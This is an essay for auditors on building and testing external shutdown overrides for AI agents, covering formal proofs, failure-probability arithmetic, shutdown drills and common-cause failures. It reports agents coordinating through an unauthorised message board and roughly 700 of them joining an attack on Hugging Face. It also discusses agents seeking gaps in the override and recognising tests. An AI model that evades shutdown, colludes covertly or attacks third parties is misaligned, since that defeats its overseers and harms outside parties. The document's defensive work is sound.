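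This works because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. For the gate, the certificate could consist of the two invariants and a short justification for each event. The company may have spent months finding invariants that work, but the checker only has to confirm each step. It doesn't matter whether the proof's author is honest, competent or human. If someone later changes the program, either the old proof no longer fits it or the changed program still satisfies the policy.

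The auditor still has to trust the checker, so it should be small. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* notes that Isabelle/HOL, the proof software behind most of seL4's verification, keeps the part that people have to trust to a minimum, and that a separate small program can check its proofs. The auditor also needs to write or at least approve the policy, and needs the actual code. If the company checks the certificate by itself on its own premises, the auditor has only the company's word for the result. Confirming that the machine is running the code that passed requires a separate check.

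### Why the method does not reach the model

Nobody can write a table like the one above for the agent itself. The agent has billions of parameters, which are numerical settings adjusted by training, and no programmer chose the steps by which they produce an answer. Researchers can prove some things about neural networks, and they compare their tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. The organisers give each tool a network, a property and a time limit, and the tool has to prove the property or find an input that violates it. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports on that year's 25 sets of problems and calls the verification of neural networks an open problem. The report on the 2026 competition, which had 30 sets, does too.

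Many of the tools start with a range for each input and calculate, layer by layer, the range of values that each artificial neuron can take. If the final range excludes every bad output, the property holds. The calculated ranges are usually wider than the true ones, and the excess grows with depth, so the result is often inconclusive. The tool then splits the problem into cases, such as one where a certain neuron is active and one where it isn't, and checks each separately. Each split can double the number of cases, so twenty splits can produce about a million.

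*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the largest network entered that year was an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Networks are entered as challenges for verification tools, so an entry doesn't mean that any tool proved anything about the network. The problem set created specifically to test transformers, the design that language models use, had two networks with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Its creators kept them to two or three layers because transformers are hard to verify, and replaced one standard component with another. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, over two million times as many as either of these networks.

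The properties are also very limited. For the two small transformers, the question was whether changing the colour values of one picture by at most 1/255 of the scale could change how the network classified it. Each picture needs its own proof, which covers only that picture and its near-copies. Broader properties are possible for very small networks. In one problem set, the task is to determine whether a controller keeps a simulated drone stable throughout a region of states. Its network has 275 parameters, according to Ladner and colleagues.

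"The agent halts when someone tells it to" can't be proved until someone defines mathematically which inputs count as an order to stop and which outputs count as halting. Bigger computers would help with the size of the networks but not with this definition.

An auditor relying on the competition's tools would also have to take a lot on trust. A tool that reports that a property fails has to produce the offending input, which the organisers can run through the network, but a reported proof stands unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. An AI coding assistant did most of the work on vibecheck, the tool that came second in 2026, over two months. It may well be sound, but a verdict of "proved" from any of these tools is not a certificate that an auditor can check independently.

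These are reasons to build the override as a small conventional program outside the model. If it includes a learned classifier, an auditor might be able to prove how the classifier behaves near particular inputs, but not that it recognises everything dangerous.

### The Governable AI proposal

In *Governable AI*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) make a much larger claim for proof, proposing an external override that they say even an AI of infinite intelligence and maximum ill will could not break. Every command from the AI goes to a rule enforcement module on a separate device. The module checks the command against a set of rules and passes it on, replaces it with a safe one or blocks it. The device also checks cryptographic signatures on the module and the rules, and does not load either if it has been altered.

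The design closely follows Anderson's conditions. Wang and colleagues list nine ways it could fail, including defects in the module, inadequate rules, a compromised operating system and a stolen signing key. They argue that each is either blocked or outside their scope, then conclude in a nine-step proof that every command reaching the equipment is acceptable.

Much of this conclusion is already in the premises, which state that the module does exactly what its specification requires and that some set of rules makes every command acceptable in every state. From these and some standard facts about signatures, the proof derives that the module and rules on the device are the ones people signed, and combines this with the premises to conclude that the commands are safe. The proof adds only the result about signatures. That result is useful, since an AI that can't forge a signature can't substitute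 its own rules, but it is much weaker than "provable safety".

In its signature argument, the paper also assumes that trying every possible key is the only way to break the cryptography, and it calculates that this would take far longer than the Earth will last. But nobody has proved that there is no faster way, and an infinitely intelligent adversary would presumably be the most likely to find one. A large enough quantum computer could break all three signature schemes that the paper names as suitable (Ed25519, RSA-3072 and ECDSA).

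The operating system is a more immediate weakness. The prototype runs on Linux, with a general-purpose rule engine suggested for the module, and Linux alone has tens of millions of lines of code. Wang and colleagues answer that the device checks the operating system's signature before loading it. This check ensures that the device loads genuine Linux, but Linux has bugs that an attacker can exploit after the check has passed. The trusted part of this system is far too large to meet Anderson's third condition.

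The rules are also harder to apply than the examples suggest. One rule is to slow down or brake when there is an obstacle. The module can apply it reliably only if it receives reliable information about obstacles. On a real road, that requires a learned perception system, as Bloomfield and Rushby found for guards on self-driving cars. The paper assumes that people can write adequate rules and explicitly leaves their completeness out of scope.

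Its main experiment avoids the difficulty. A small language model, GPT-4o-mini, planned routes across grids made of road and non-road squares. Alone, it succeeded 90% of the time on 3×3 grids and 10% on 7×7 grids. When the module rejected every move off the road and requested another, the model succeeded every time. The rule was complete because the researchers had built the whole world it applied to. In other tests, the device blocked an altered module from running and stopped another program from opening the equipment's control port. These are reasonable checks that the parts work, but they did not include a determined attacker.

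The written proof also has an error in its last step, which cites itself as a reason. This is presumably a misprint for the previous step, but a proof checker would have rejected it. An auditor who receives a proof of this kind should ask for a version that a machine can check.

### What a correct proof leaves open

Even a machine-checked proof can prove the wrong property. The gate's two seemingly adequate invariants can both hold while the gate lets the agent back online after a stop order. Suppose the controller sends a renewal, someone orders a stop a moment later, and the stop order reaches the gate first. The gate closes. Then the renewal arrives with a genuine signature and makes the permission valid again, so the gate reopens and the agent is back online for up to a minute after the stop.

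The remedy is a fourth variable, "stopped", which a stop order sets and only a person can clear. The program ignores renewals while "stopped" is set, and the invariant becomes "gate open implies permission valid and not stopped". The proof could not have revealed the original error, because the error was in the description of what the gate should do. Errors of this type were the largest group in the incidents that HSE analysed. Auditors can look for them by asking people who did not write the specification to invent sequences that satisfy it and still end badly.

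The model can also fail to match the machine. In the table, the permission expires as seconds pass. If the gate's clock stops, that event never occurs, and the gate can stay open indefinitely without breaking either invariant. The seL4 developers publish a list of such assumptions for their own proof. They assume that the hardware works, that several hundred lines of low-level code are right, and that 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in the correct initial state. They also assume that no device writes directly to memory in a way that could overwrite the kernel, unless someone has verified the software that controls the device. AI servers contain many graphics processors and network cards, which normally do write directly to memory. This is a good reason to run the gate on a separate, simpler machine.

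Proofs about neural networks have a similar gap between the mathematical model and the machine that runs it. Many tools assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. In 2026 the organisers of the VNN-COMP verification competition had to tighten their rules because the old ones allowed one tool to prove a property while another produced an accepted counterexample to it.

Finally, a proof about the gate can't rule out routes around it. Anderson's second condition requires that there be none, and auditors have to check this on the actual network by listing every connection from the agent's servers and every service that acts on the agent's behalf. Some routes are hard to list. The seL4 proof that secrets don't leak, for example, covers only the channels in its model, and its developers acknowledge that it leaves out timing channels, in which one program signals to another by how long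 it takes to do things.

### The argument over guaranteed-safe AI

Some researchers want proofs to cover what an AI does to the world, as well as the override that stops it. In 2024 David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others proposed a programme called guaranteed safe AI. It needs a mathematical model of the world in which the AI acts, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that issues a checkable certificate showing that, according to the model, the AI meets the specification. The certificate may give an upper limit on the probability of harm when certainty isn't possible.

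Bloomfield and Rushby call such proposals "speculative". Engineers who promise to keep faults out of a critical component typically aim for less than one failure in a billion demands. Testing alone cannot establish a rate that low. Engineers would also need to understand the component, and nobody understands a large neural network well enough. The competition results support this objection as it applies to proofs about the network itself.

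Proponents can reply that nobody needs to understand the network. The AI could attach a proof to each action it proposes, and a small gatekeeper could check the proof and refuse the action if the proof failed. This is proof-carrying code applied to actions. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro have argued that AI systems will also be able to write the proofs, which would remove much of the labour that seL4 required. The AI would not have to be trustworthy, because the gatekeeper would check each proof regardless of who wrote it.

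This answers the objections about opacity and cost fairly well, but it does not supply the model of the world that the proof needs. To prove that a new drug will not harm patients, for example, the verifier would need a mathematical model of the human body accurate enough to trust, and no such model exists. Proponents suggest using cautious models, which allow for more possible harms than there are. But a model cautious enough to make up for everything biologists don't know would probably lead the gatekeeper to reject every drug.

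The seL4 developers accept that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain, which people have to check by other means. They still consider a short list of explicit assumptions far easier to check than thousands of lines of code. That is true of the gate, whose assumptions would fit on a page and include things an engineer can test, such as the clock and the network connections. The list for an agent that negotiates contracts or gives medical advice would have to include a theory of how people respond to the agent.

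## Testing the override and calculating the chance of hidden failure

A formal proof can cover the gate's program, but it can't show that the power switch in channel B will open today. The contactor's metal contacts may have welded together months ago, and because the servers would keep running normally, nobody would notice until someone tried to cut the power. Engineers therefore operate the real equipment at intervals to check that it works. They call this proof testing, though it doesn't involve mathematical proof. They also use a short formula to estimate the probability that a fault has appeared since the last test.

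### The average chance of a hidden fault

Suppose that dangerous undetected failures occur in channel B at a constant rate λ, and that engineers test the channel every T hours and repair whatever they find. Immediately after a test, the chance that the channel is broken is zero. After t hours it is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt when λt is small. The chance therefore climbs in an almost straight line from zero to λT just before the next test. A demand can come at any moment, so the figure that matters is the average over the interval, which is half the final value:

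PFD ≈ λT/2

PFD stands for probability of failure on demand, the average chance that the override doesn't act when someone needs it. The factor of one half is there because a fault that appears at a random moment between two tests stays hidden, on average, for half the interval.

Suppose λ, the rate of hidden faults, is 2 per million hours, or about one fault in 57 years. A year has 8,760 hours, so yearly tests give a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.000002 × 8,760 / 2, or about 0.0088. The channel would fail on about one demand in 114.

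IEC 61508 sorts functions that rarely have to act into four safety integrity levels (SILs) according to their PFD.

| Level | Average PFD | Fails at most |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1 demand in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 1 demand in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1 demand in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 1 demand in 10,000 |

Channel B falls just inside SIL 2. The company couldn't claim SIL 2 on this number alone, because the standard also has requirements for how engineers design and document the equipment. The PFD also has to include operator error. If someone has to notice that the agent has gone beyond its task, and HSE's assumption of one missed action in ten applies, the override fails about 11% of the time. That is too often even for SIL 1, and a better contactor would make almost no difference.

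An auditor should ask where λ came from. For a mass-produced part, the manufacturer can estimate it from service records. A thousand contactors accumulate 8.76 million hours in a year, and at the illustrative rate about 17 of them would develop a hidden fault. No such records exist for a stop controller that a company built for itself. A PFD calculated from an invented λ would be as meaningless as the probability of one in a hundred billion that AECL assigned to the Therac-25's computer.

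Fail-safe design reduces λ, the rate of undetected failures. When the controller has to keep renewing the agent's permission, a crash or a broken link stops the agent within a minute, so these faults no longer count as undetected. Faults such as a welded contactor or a stopped clock still count as undetected.

### Faults that the test misses

The formula assumes that each test finds every fault. Real tests miss some, and those stay until someone replaces or overhauls the equipment. If a test finds a share c of the faults and the equipment has a life of L hours, the PFD has two parts:

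PFD ≈ cλT/2 + (1 − c)λL/2

With yearly tests that find 90% of faults, and a ten-year life, the first part is 0.0079 and the second is 0.0088. The total is about 0.017, almost twice the earlier figure, and channel B drops from SIL 2 to SIL 1. The test misses only a tenth of the faults, but these contribute more than half of the PFD because they accumulate for ten years.

Testing more often has a limited effect. With the same coverage, monthly tests lower the PFD to 0.0094, and no test schedule can lower it below 0.0088. Raising the coverage to 99% while still testing yearly lowers it to 0.0095, about the same as monthly tests. An auditor who hears that a company tests its override every month should therefore ask what the test includes.

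Tests often miss faults because they end too early in the chain. An engineer who presses the stop button and sees "command sent" on a screen has not tested the contactor. Shutting down the servers before opening the contactor doesn't show that the contactor can interrupt the full current. Revoking a dummy account in channel A doesn't show that the controller can find all the credentials of a busy agent.

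Testing both channels at once can also hide a failure in one of them. If the power goes off, the agent stops whether or not channel A has worked, so channel A could be broken for years while the override passes every test. Engineers need to test each channel with the other disabled, then check that they have switched the other back on.

The company can estimate coverage by planting faults. Someone who isn't running the test disconnects a wire, gives the agent an unrecorded credential or lengthens a timeout, and the company counts how many of these faults the test reveals. If it reveals 18 out of 20, the best estimate is 90%, but the true figure could plausibly be from 68% to 99%. The estimate is also probably too high, because people can only plant faults they have thought of.

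In September 2026, Matthew Rogers, an industrial control systems specialist at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, told companies that run critical infrastructure that small, isolated tests may give them a good impression. Only a real test of the entire system can show whether that impression is right, he said, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Preps CI Fortify Recovery Guidance, Urges Testing*.

### What a run of clean tests can show

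Without a trustworthy λ, the auditor can try to work backwards from the test results. If the override fails with probability p on each demand, the chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. The usual standard is 95% confidence. To meet it, the run has to be long enough that an override with a failure probability of p or worse would have had at most a 5% chance of getting through it. This gives (1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, or

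n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The table shows how many clean tests this requires and how long they take at one drill a month or, on an automated test cluster, one every five minutes.

| Claimed failure rate, at most | Clean tests needed | One a month | One every five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 25 years | 25 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 250 years | 10 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 2,500 years | 104 days |

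Ten years of monthly drills give 120 tests. If the override passes all of them, the results support only the claim that it fails in no more than about 2.5% of demands, which is SIL 1. The override may be far more reliable than that, but one that fails one time in 40 would still have a 5% chance of passing all 120 drills.

If one test fails, the company needs 473 tests in total, instead of 299, to support the claim that the override fails at most 1 time in 100. In practice, the company will repair the fault. The earlier tests then no longer apply to the current override, so a cautious auditor restarts the count.

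### Why tests cannot establish very high reliability

Butler and Finelli of NASA applied this kind of arithmetic to aircraft in their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They started from a common requirement for life-critical systems, that the chance of failure during a ten-hour flight be no more than one in a billion. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in ten billion hours. Observing one failure would take on average over a million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

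Even if programmers fix each bug they find, testing a program until it reaches the required level would take far too long. Butler and Finelli estimated the time using data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one of them, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required level, and the last bug would appear so rarely that finding it alone would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, the estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

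Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini published a similar conclusion in the same year, using a different argument. If someone knows nothing about a program in advance and regards every failure rate as equally plausible, then after the program has run for some period without failing, the chance that it will run equally long again without failing is only about one half. For the stop controller, 120 clean drills would justify only about a 50% chance that the next 120 will also be clean. Anyone who wants to be nearly certain about the next ten years needs a much longer record or good reasons, from outside the tests, to have been optimistic at the start. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels of reliability that anyone can claim with scientific justification "relatively modest".

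According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating SIL 4 software, although another part of the standard states that such tests can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

Testing an override is still useful because an override usually needs much less reliability than an aircraft's flight controls. A flight computer may process ten inputs a second, any of which could make it fail, while the stop controller may face one demand a year. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that rarely have to respond but that engineers can test quickly. In their example, a system that receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to test needs only 16 days of testing to show that it meets the one-in-a-billion requirement. They warn that slow systems usually take longer to test and that someone has to check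 whether each answer was right. A shutdown drill takes minutes, but the table shows that a company with an automated test cluster could support a claim of 1 in 100 in about a day.

Testing a claim of one failure in a million demands would take about three million drills without a failure, or 28 years at one drill every five minutes. A company that makes such a claim for its stop controller therefore needs evidence from a source other than testing.

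### When the service changes every week

These calculations rest on three assumptions, and an AI service that changes every week strains all of them.

The λT/2 formula treats faults as random wear. That suits the contactor, which ages, but not the software in channel A. Butler and Finelli point out that software faults are there from the start. The software is no more likely to fail a year after the last test than the day after it. Repeating an identical test on an unchanged program therefore shows very little, and 299 runs of the same drill may count as only one test.

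The tests also have to resemble real emergencies. In 2% of these, for example, the agent might hold the one type of credential that the revocation routine overlooks. If the company's drills include that credential at the same rate, 299 drills will almost certainly reveal the fault. But if every drill starts with a standard agent that has standard credentials, the drills will never reveal it.

Nobody knows the right proportions of each kind of emergency to test, because real emergencies are rare and each new model or tool can produce a new kind. An agent that is trying to avoid being stopped makes this worse. If the override fails in one situation out of 10,000, the agent may look for that one. A statistical claim about typical demands on the override then gives little reassurance, so the auditor has to rely more on proof and on people who deliberately look for ways around the override.

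The remaining assumption, that the system has not changed since the test, does not hold. Over ten years of monthly drills, a service updated weekly goes through about 520 versions, most of which never undergo a drill. The current version has probably had one drill at most. At 95% confidence, one clean drill only rules out an override that fails more than 95% of the time.

An update can also break an override that used to work. λT/2 applies here too, with λ as the rate of harmful changes. Suppose that one weekly update in 200 silently disables channel A. λ is then about 30 per million hours, 15 times the contactor's rate. With yearly tests, the channel would be broken 12% of the time on average. Monthly tests would reduce this to about 1.1%, and weekly tests to 0.25%.

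Running the drill on each update before release is better still, because the faults it can find never reach the live service. If the drill finds 90% of faults, there would still be a 2.6% chance after a year that a harmful update had slipped past. The contactor doesn't need a weekly test, so the company can test the hardware on a fixed schedule and run the software drills with each update.

Lu likewise wants a new check after any relevant change of configuration, but hopes that teams can reuse evidence where nothing relevant has changed. Lu says that deciding what is relevant is still a research problem. A new colour scheme on the operator's screen presumably has no effect on the contactor, but other changes are harder to judge. The new component in the Washington Metro's faulty track circuit, for example, met its specification. An auditor should require anyone who wants to skip the drill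 after a change to show that the change is irrelevant.

### What guidance exists

In October 2026, three US agencies (the standards institute NIST, the intelligence agency NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, a set of ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. The practices are for incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that breach the limits its operator has set. They include shutting down undesired activity and verifying containment before letting agents resume.

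*When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a summary of the guidance by lawyers in The National Law Review, lists drills among the preparations but doesn't specify that anyone has to stop a running agent in them. A drill can be a tabletop exercise, in which people talk through an imagined emergency. Participants in a NIST workshop in May 2026 discussed such exercises for agent failures, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. A tabletop exercise can reveal that nobody knows who is allowed to press the stop button, but it can't detect a hardware fault such as a welded contactor.

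Two other parts of the guidance come closer to a proof test. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that operators should test their controls before deploying them, including by having people and AI systems attack them. After an incident, operators should confirm that shutdown mechanisms work before restarting any agents. Neither article mentions regular tests between deployment and an incident, when hidden faults accumulate.

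Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* (2026) proposes a more specific test, a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation tells an agent to stop and then checks that it has stopped acting and can no longer reach any systems. The article advises organisations that buy or use agents, and doesn't report a drill that an AI developer has carried out. It argues that the drill has to involve several agents working as a team, and cites an incident from July 2026. OpenAI was running about 1,200 agents in internal security tests, supposedly isolated from each other. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A company that had practised stopping only one agent would have had little idea whether it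 could stop that many.

### A shutdown drill for the stop controller

A drill for the company's stop controller needs a realistic workload. Several agents work together on a task and have already delegated and scheduled other work, as in the test of coordinated shutdown. At least one agent has instructions to keep going whatever happens, and the controller doesn't announce the stop. Otherwise the agents might stop because they were told to, and the drill wouldn't test the two channels. Models can sometimes recognise a test, so a drill gives better evidence about external equipment than about an agent's willingness to obey.

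The auditor chooses when to run each drill and tells neither the operators nor the engineers who maintain the controller. In some drills, the auditor phones the operator on duty and orders a stop. In others, an agent starts to do something outside its task, and the operator has to notice. Records of past incidents are a good source for these scenarios because replaying an incident makes a drill more like a real demand. The agencies' guidance also suggests such replays to verify that improved controls would have caught the incident. In every drill, the operator presses the real button, and an engineer stands by with a separate way to cut the agents' power if the override fails.

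The auditor and the company agree on the measurements and the limits before the drill. For channel A, with permissions that last 60 seconds, they might look like this:

| Measurement | Where the evidence comes from | Passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Time to stop | Databases' own logs of the last request they accepted from any of the agents | Under 60 seconds from the press of the button |
| Surviving processes | A list of running programs from the system that manages the servers, compared with a list from before the drill | Only the agents' own computing remains, with nothing outside their servers |
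| Remaining access | An attempt to use every credential held by the agents or by anything they started | Every attempt fails |

The second row needs care because channel A is meant to let the agents keep computing. Channel B has a stricter limit, under which no program may be running on those servers and a power meter should read zero. The company also has to check beyond the servers it switched off. Participants in the NIST workshop warned that isolating a single machine may not contain an agent that uses several tools and connected services. A second check should come after the last scheduled job was due to start, because a waiting job looks the same as one the controller has cancelled.

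Remaining access is probably the easiest measurement to get wrong. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a security company executive complains that the agencies' list of things to monitor covers the model, its surrounding software, the machines and the network, but leaves out identities and access tokens, which an agent uses to act on other services. He has a commercial interest, but the point is sound. A token that the agent obtained from an outside service may keep working after the company has revoked all its own credentials. If the drill tests only the credentials in the controller's records, it will miss the ones that matter most, so the auditor should also get lists from the services that issue and accept credentials.

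Lu's independent verifier can do the recording. Neither the agents nor the software that carries out the shutdown can change its criteria or its records. The restriction on the shutdown software matters even if nobody is dishonest, because a stop controller with a faulty list of credentials will revoke everything on the list and report complete success. A verifier that relied on the same list would also report success.

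The verifier doesn't have to be as capable as the agents. Conventional software can check whether a process is still running, which is far easier than predicting what an agent might do next. Lu wants the verifier to record what it checked, what evidence it found and what it could not resolve. A pass confirms only the conditions the verifier checked. For a later audit, the record should also include the version of every component, the scenario, the person who triggered the stop and any deliberately planted fault.

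Real stops can add to this record. If a network fault makes the agents' permissions lapse, the company can check the databases' logs to see whether the databases refused the next request. This tests that part of channel A without a planned exercise, but it doesn't test the button or the operator.

The auditor needs the results of all drills, including failed and abandoned ones. If a company repeats each failed drill until it passes and keeps only the last result, it could present 120 successful drills for an override that fails half the time.

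## Common-cause failure: when every channel fails together

With yearly tests, a single channel of the stop controller fails on about one demand in 114. Engineers who need better reliability usually add a second channel, so that the override fails only if both are broken at once. The large improvement they calculate depends on the channels breaking for unrelated reasons, but real channels often share a power supply, a maintenance crew or a mistake in the specification.

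### The beta factor

Suppose channel A develops dangerous undetected failures at the same rate λ as channel B, 2 per million hours, and engineers test both on the same day each year. If the channels fail independently, the chance that both are broken t hours after a test is about λt × λt, and its average over the interval T between tests is

PFD ≈ (λT)²/3

This comes to about 0.0001, 86 times lower than for one channel. Squaring the one-channel figure would give (λT)²/4, which is too low because both channels are most likely to be broken at the same time of year, just before the test.

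Now suppose that some faults break both channels at once. The beta factor, β, is the share of a channel's dangerous failures that also disable the other channel. The formula becomes

PFD ≈ ((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2

The first term covers faults that affect only one channel. They occur at the reduced rate (1 − β)λ and defeat the override only if both channels have one. The second term covers shared faults, which occur at the rate βλ. A single shared fault defeats the override, so this term has the same form as the formula for a single channel.

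| Beta factor | PFD with two channels | Improvement over one channel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00010 | 86 times |
| 1% | 0.00019 | 47 times |
| 5% | 0.00053 | 17 times |
| 10% | 0.00096 | 9 times |
| 20% | 0.0018 | 5 times |

With a beta factor of 10%, shared faults make up a tenth of each channel's faults but account for over 90% of the PFD. Adding a third channel would lower the PFD only from 0.00096 to 0.00088, because in this model a shared fault disables all three. Halving the beta factor to 5% would lower it much more.

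Testing the channels six months apart also helps, at almost no extra cost. Each channel still gets one test a year, but the tests now reveal a shared fault within six months instead of twelve. This roughly halves the PFD, to 0.0005, provided that engineers who find a fault in one channel immediately check the other.

### Where the number comes from

In principle, a company could estimate β as the fraction of hidden faults found in channel A that had also disabled channel B, but it would find too few faults for a precise estimate. A hundred companies with identical stop controllers would together find fewer than two hidden faults a year in channel A, so they might have 20 after about eleven years. If two of those had also disabled channel B, the best estimate of β would be 10%, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 32%. The PFD could then be as low as 0.0002 or as high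 as 0.003.

Engineers therefore usually estimate β with a checklist. The IEC 61508 checklist gives points for measures such as physical separation, different technologies, staff training and control of the environment. The total score selects a basic value between 0.5% and 5% for the electronics that process signals, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and final devices such as channel B's contactor. The checklist's questions are good, but the points reflect expert judgement, and it was written without AI agents in mind. An auditor should recalculate the PFD with β doubled and check whether the company's claim still holds. The two-channel override is just inside SIL 3 when β is 10%, and drops to SIL 2 at 10.5%.

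### A fault tree for the stop controller

Engineers draw a fault tree to find which shared fault to fix, because a single percentage doesn't identify it. The tree starts from the accident and works back to the events that could cause it.

Suppose the company built both channels the older way, so that each waits for a stop command. Each channel has its own controller with its own connection to the stop button. Both controllers send their commands over one management network, which engineers use to administer the servers. The tree looks like this:

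- The agent keeps acting after a stop order, if both channels fail:
  - Channel A fails, if any one of these happens:
    - A1: the revocation routine misses a credential
    - A2: the identity service doesn't respond
    - N: the management network doesn't deliver commands
  - Channel B fails, if any one of these happens:
    - B1: the contactor has welded shut
    - B2: the unit that operates the contactor hangs
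    - N: the management network doesn't deliver commands

Writing "or" as addition and "and" as multiplication turns the tree into (A1 + A2 + N)(B1 + B2 + N). In this kind of algebra N × N is just N, and any combination that includes N adds nothing to N alone. The expression therefore simplifies to

N + A1·B1 + A1·B2 + A2·B1 + A2·B2

Each of these five terms is a minimal cut set, meaning a set of events that together cause the accident but would not if any one of them were removed. A1 and N together would also cause it, but that set isn't minimal because N alone is enough. An auditor most needs to find minimal cut sets that contain only one event. Here, that event is N, the failure of the management network.

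Suppose the network fails to deliver one command in 1,000, and the other faults give each channel a PFD of 0.0088. The four pairs contribute about 0.0001 in total and the network failure, N, contributes 0.001, so the override fails on about 0.0011 of demands. If different teams documented the two channels, they might have used different names for the network. An analyst would then treat its failure as two independent events and calculate about 0.00012, roughly a ninth of the correct figure.

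Expiring permissions would largely remove N from the tree, because the agent would stop if the network failed. A network that delivered false renewals could still defeat both channels, so the tree would need a separate event for that.

### Salem: two breakers and one neglected latch

Salem Unit 1, a nuclear reactor in New Jersey, had two circuit breakers in series on the power supply that held up its control rods. Opening either breaker would drop the rods into the core and shut the reactor down. The breakers were also designed to fail safe, each opening when a coil lost its voltage.

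On 22 February 1983, the water level in a steam generator fell too low and the protection system cut the voltage to both coils, but neither breaker opened. The operators had seen the level falling and ordered a manual trip at about the same moment. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's analysis, *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, the manual trip worked because it also energised a second device on each breaker, a shunt trip coil, which opened the breaker by a different mechanism.

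Nobody noticed that the automatic trip had failed. NRC (1983) explained why in answers to questions from Senator Joseph Biden. The operators were dealing with numerous other alarms and a problem with the manual switch, and their command had arrived only 3.6 seconds after the automatic one. The staff later examined a computer printout that showed the automatic signal first, so they concluded that this signal had opened the breakers. They checked the order of the events but not the time between them, and no procedure explicitly told anyone to do so. The plant's management approved a restart the next day.

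On 25 February, both breakers failed again, and the operators shut the reactor down by hand about 25 seconds later. The company discovered the first failure only on 26 February, when it re-examined the printout after questions from the NRC. Salem's staff had counted the earlier shutdown as a pass without establishing which mechanism caused it.

Dircks (1983), in *Salem Restart Status Report*, attributed the failures to friction in the latches that should have released the breakers. Dirt, wear, a lack of lubrication and corrosion from improper lubrication had probably all contributed. The two breakers shared a design, and neither had received preventive maintenance since installation. When technicians did work on them in January 1983, the work order classed the job as not safety-related, so quality inspectors didn't review it. Both breakers opened properly on 20 February, two days before they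 failed together.

There had been warnings at the neighbouring Unit 2, where one breaker failed a test in August 1982 and one failed to open during a real trip in January 1983. When one channel in a redundant pair fails from a cause that both share, that failure may be the only warning before both fail. It is easy to dismiss as harmless because the other channel still works.

NRC's analysis used a beta factor of 19%, nearly twice the highest basic value in the IEC 61508 checklist. Its model assumed that one of the two trip systems would fail on 1.5 demands in 1,000, and that the other would then fail 19% of the time. This puts the chance of both failing at 2.8 in 10,000, compared with about 2 in a million if the failures were independent. When NRC staff worked out how often operators should test such breakers, they did the calculation twice, once treating the pair as a single system and once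 treating the breakers as independent. An auditor who distrusts a company's beta factor can find upper and lower bounds in the same way.

### Ariane 501: a backup with the same program

Unlike Salem's breakers, which deteriorated together over years, identical software can fail together without any deterioration. In June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket (flight 501) broke up less than 40 seconds after its main engine ignited. It carried two identical computers that tracked its movement, one active and one as a backup, running software that engineers had reused from Ariane 4. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4 had, and a number in the program became too large for the space reserved for it. The backup computer shut down, and the active one did the same within a tenth of a second. The rocket's main computer then read an error message as flight data and swung the engine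 nozzles as far as they would go.

Ariane 5's specification required each computer to shut down when it encountered such an error. This makes sense for a random hardware fault, because the backup will normally still work. But if the fault is in the program, the backup receives the same number and fails in the same way. For such faults in identical software with identical inputs, the beta factor is practically 100%. The routine that failed served no purpose after liftoff.

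### Twenty-seven programs for one job

The obvious remedy is to have different people write each channel's program. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification without discussing the work with each other. Each program decided from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment.

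Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million inputs. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. Based on their individual failure rates, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs if their failures had been independent. Two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs, and these weren't typing errors. Four students had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. Others forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of either zero or 180 degrees. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other programs. Every shared fault that Knight and Leveson had analysed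 by then affected programs from both universities, so a shared teacher can't explain them.

For an override that needs only one of two programs to work, the useful figure is how often both fail. Knight and Leveson's table of joint failures implies an average of about 11 per million inputs for pairs with one program from each university. A single program fails on about 700 per million, so adding the second helps a great deal. But if the programs failed independently, both would fail on fewer than one input in a million.

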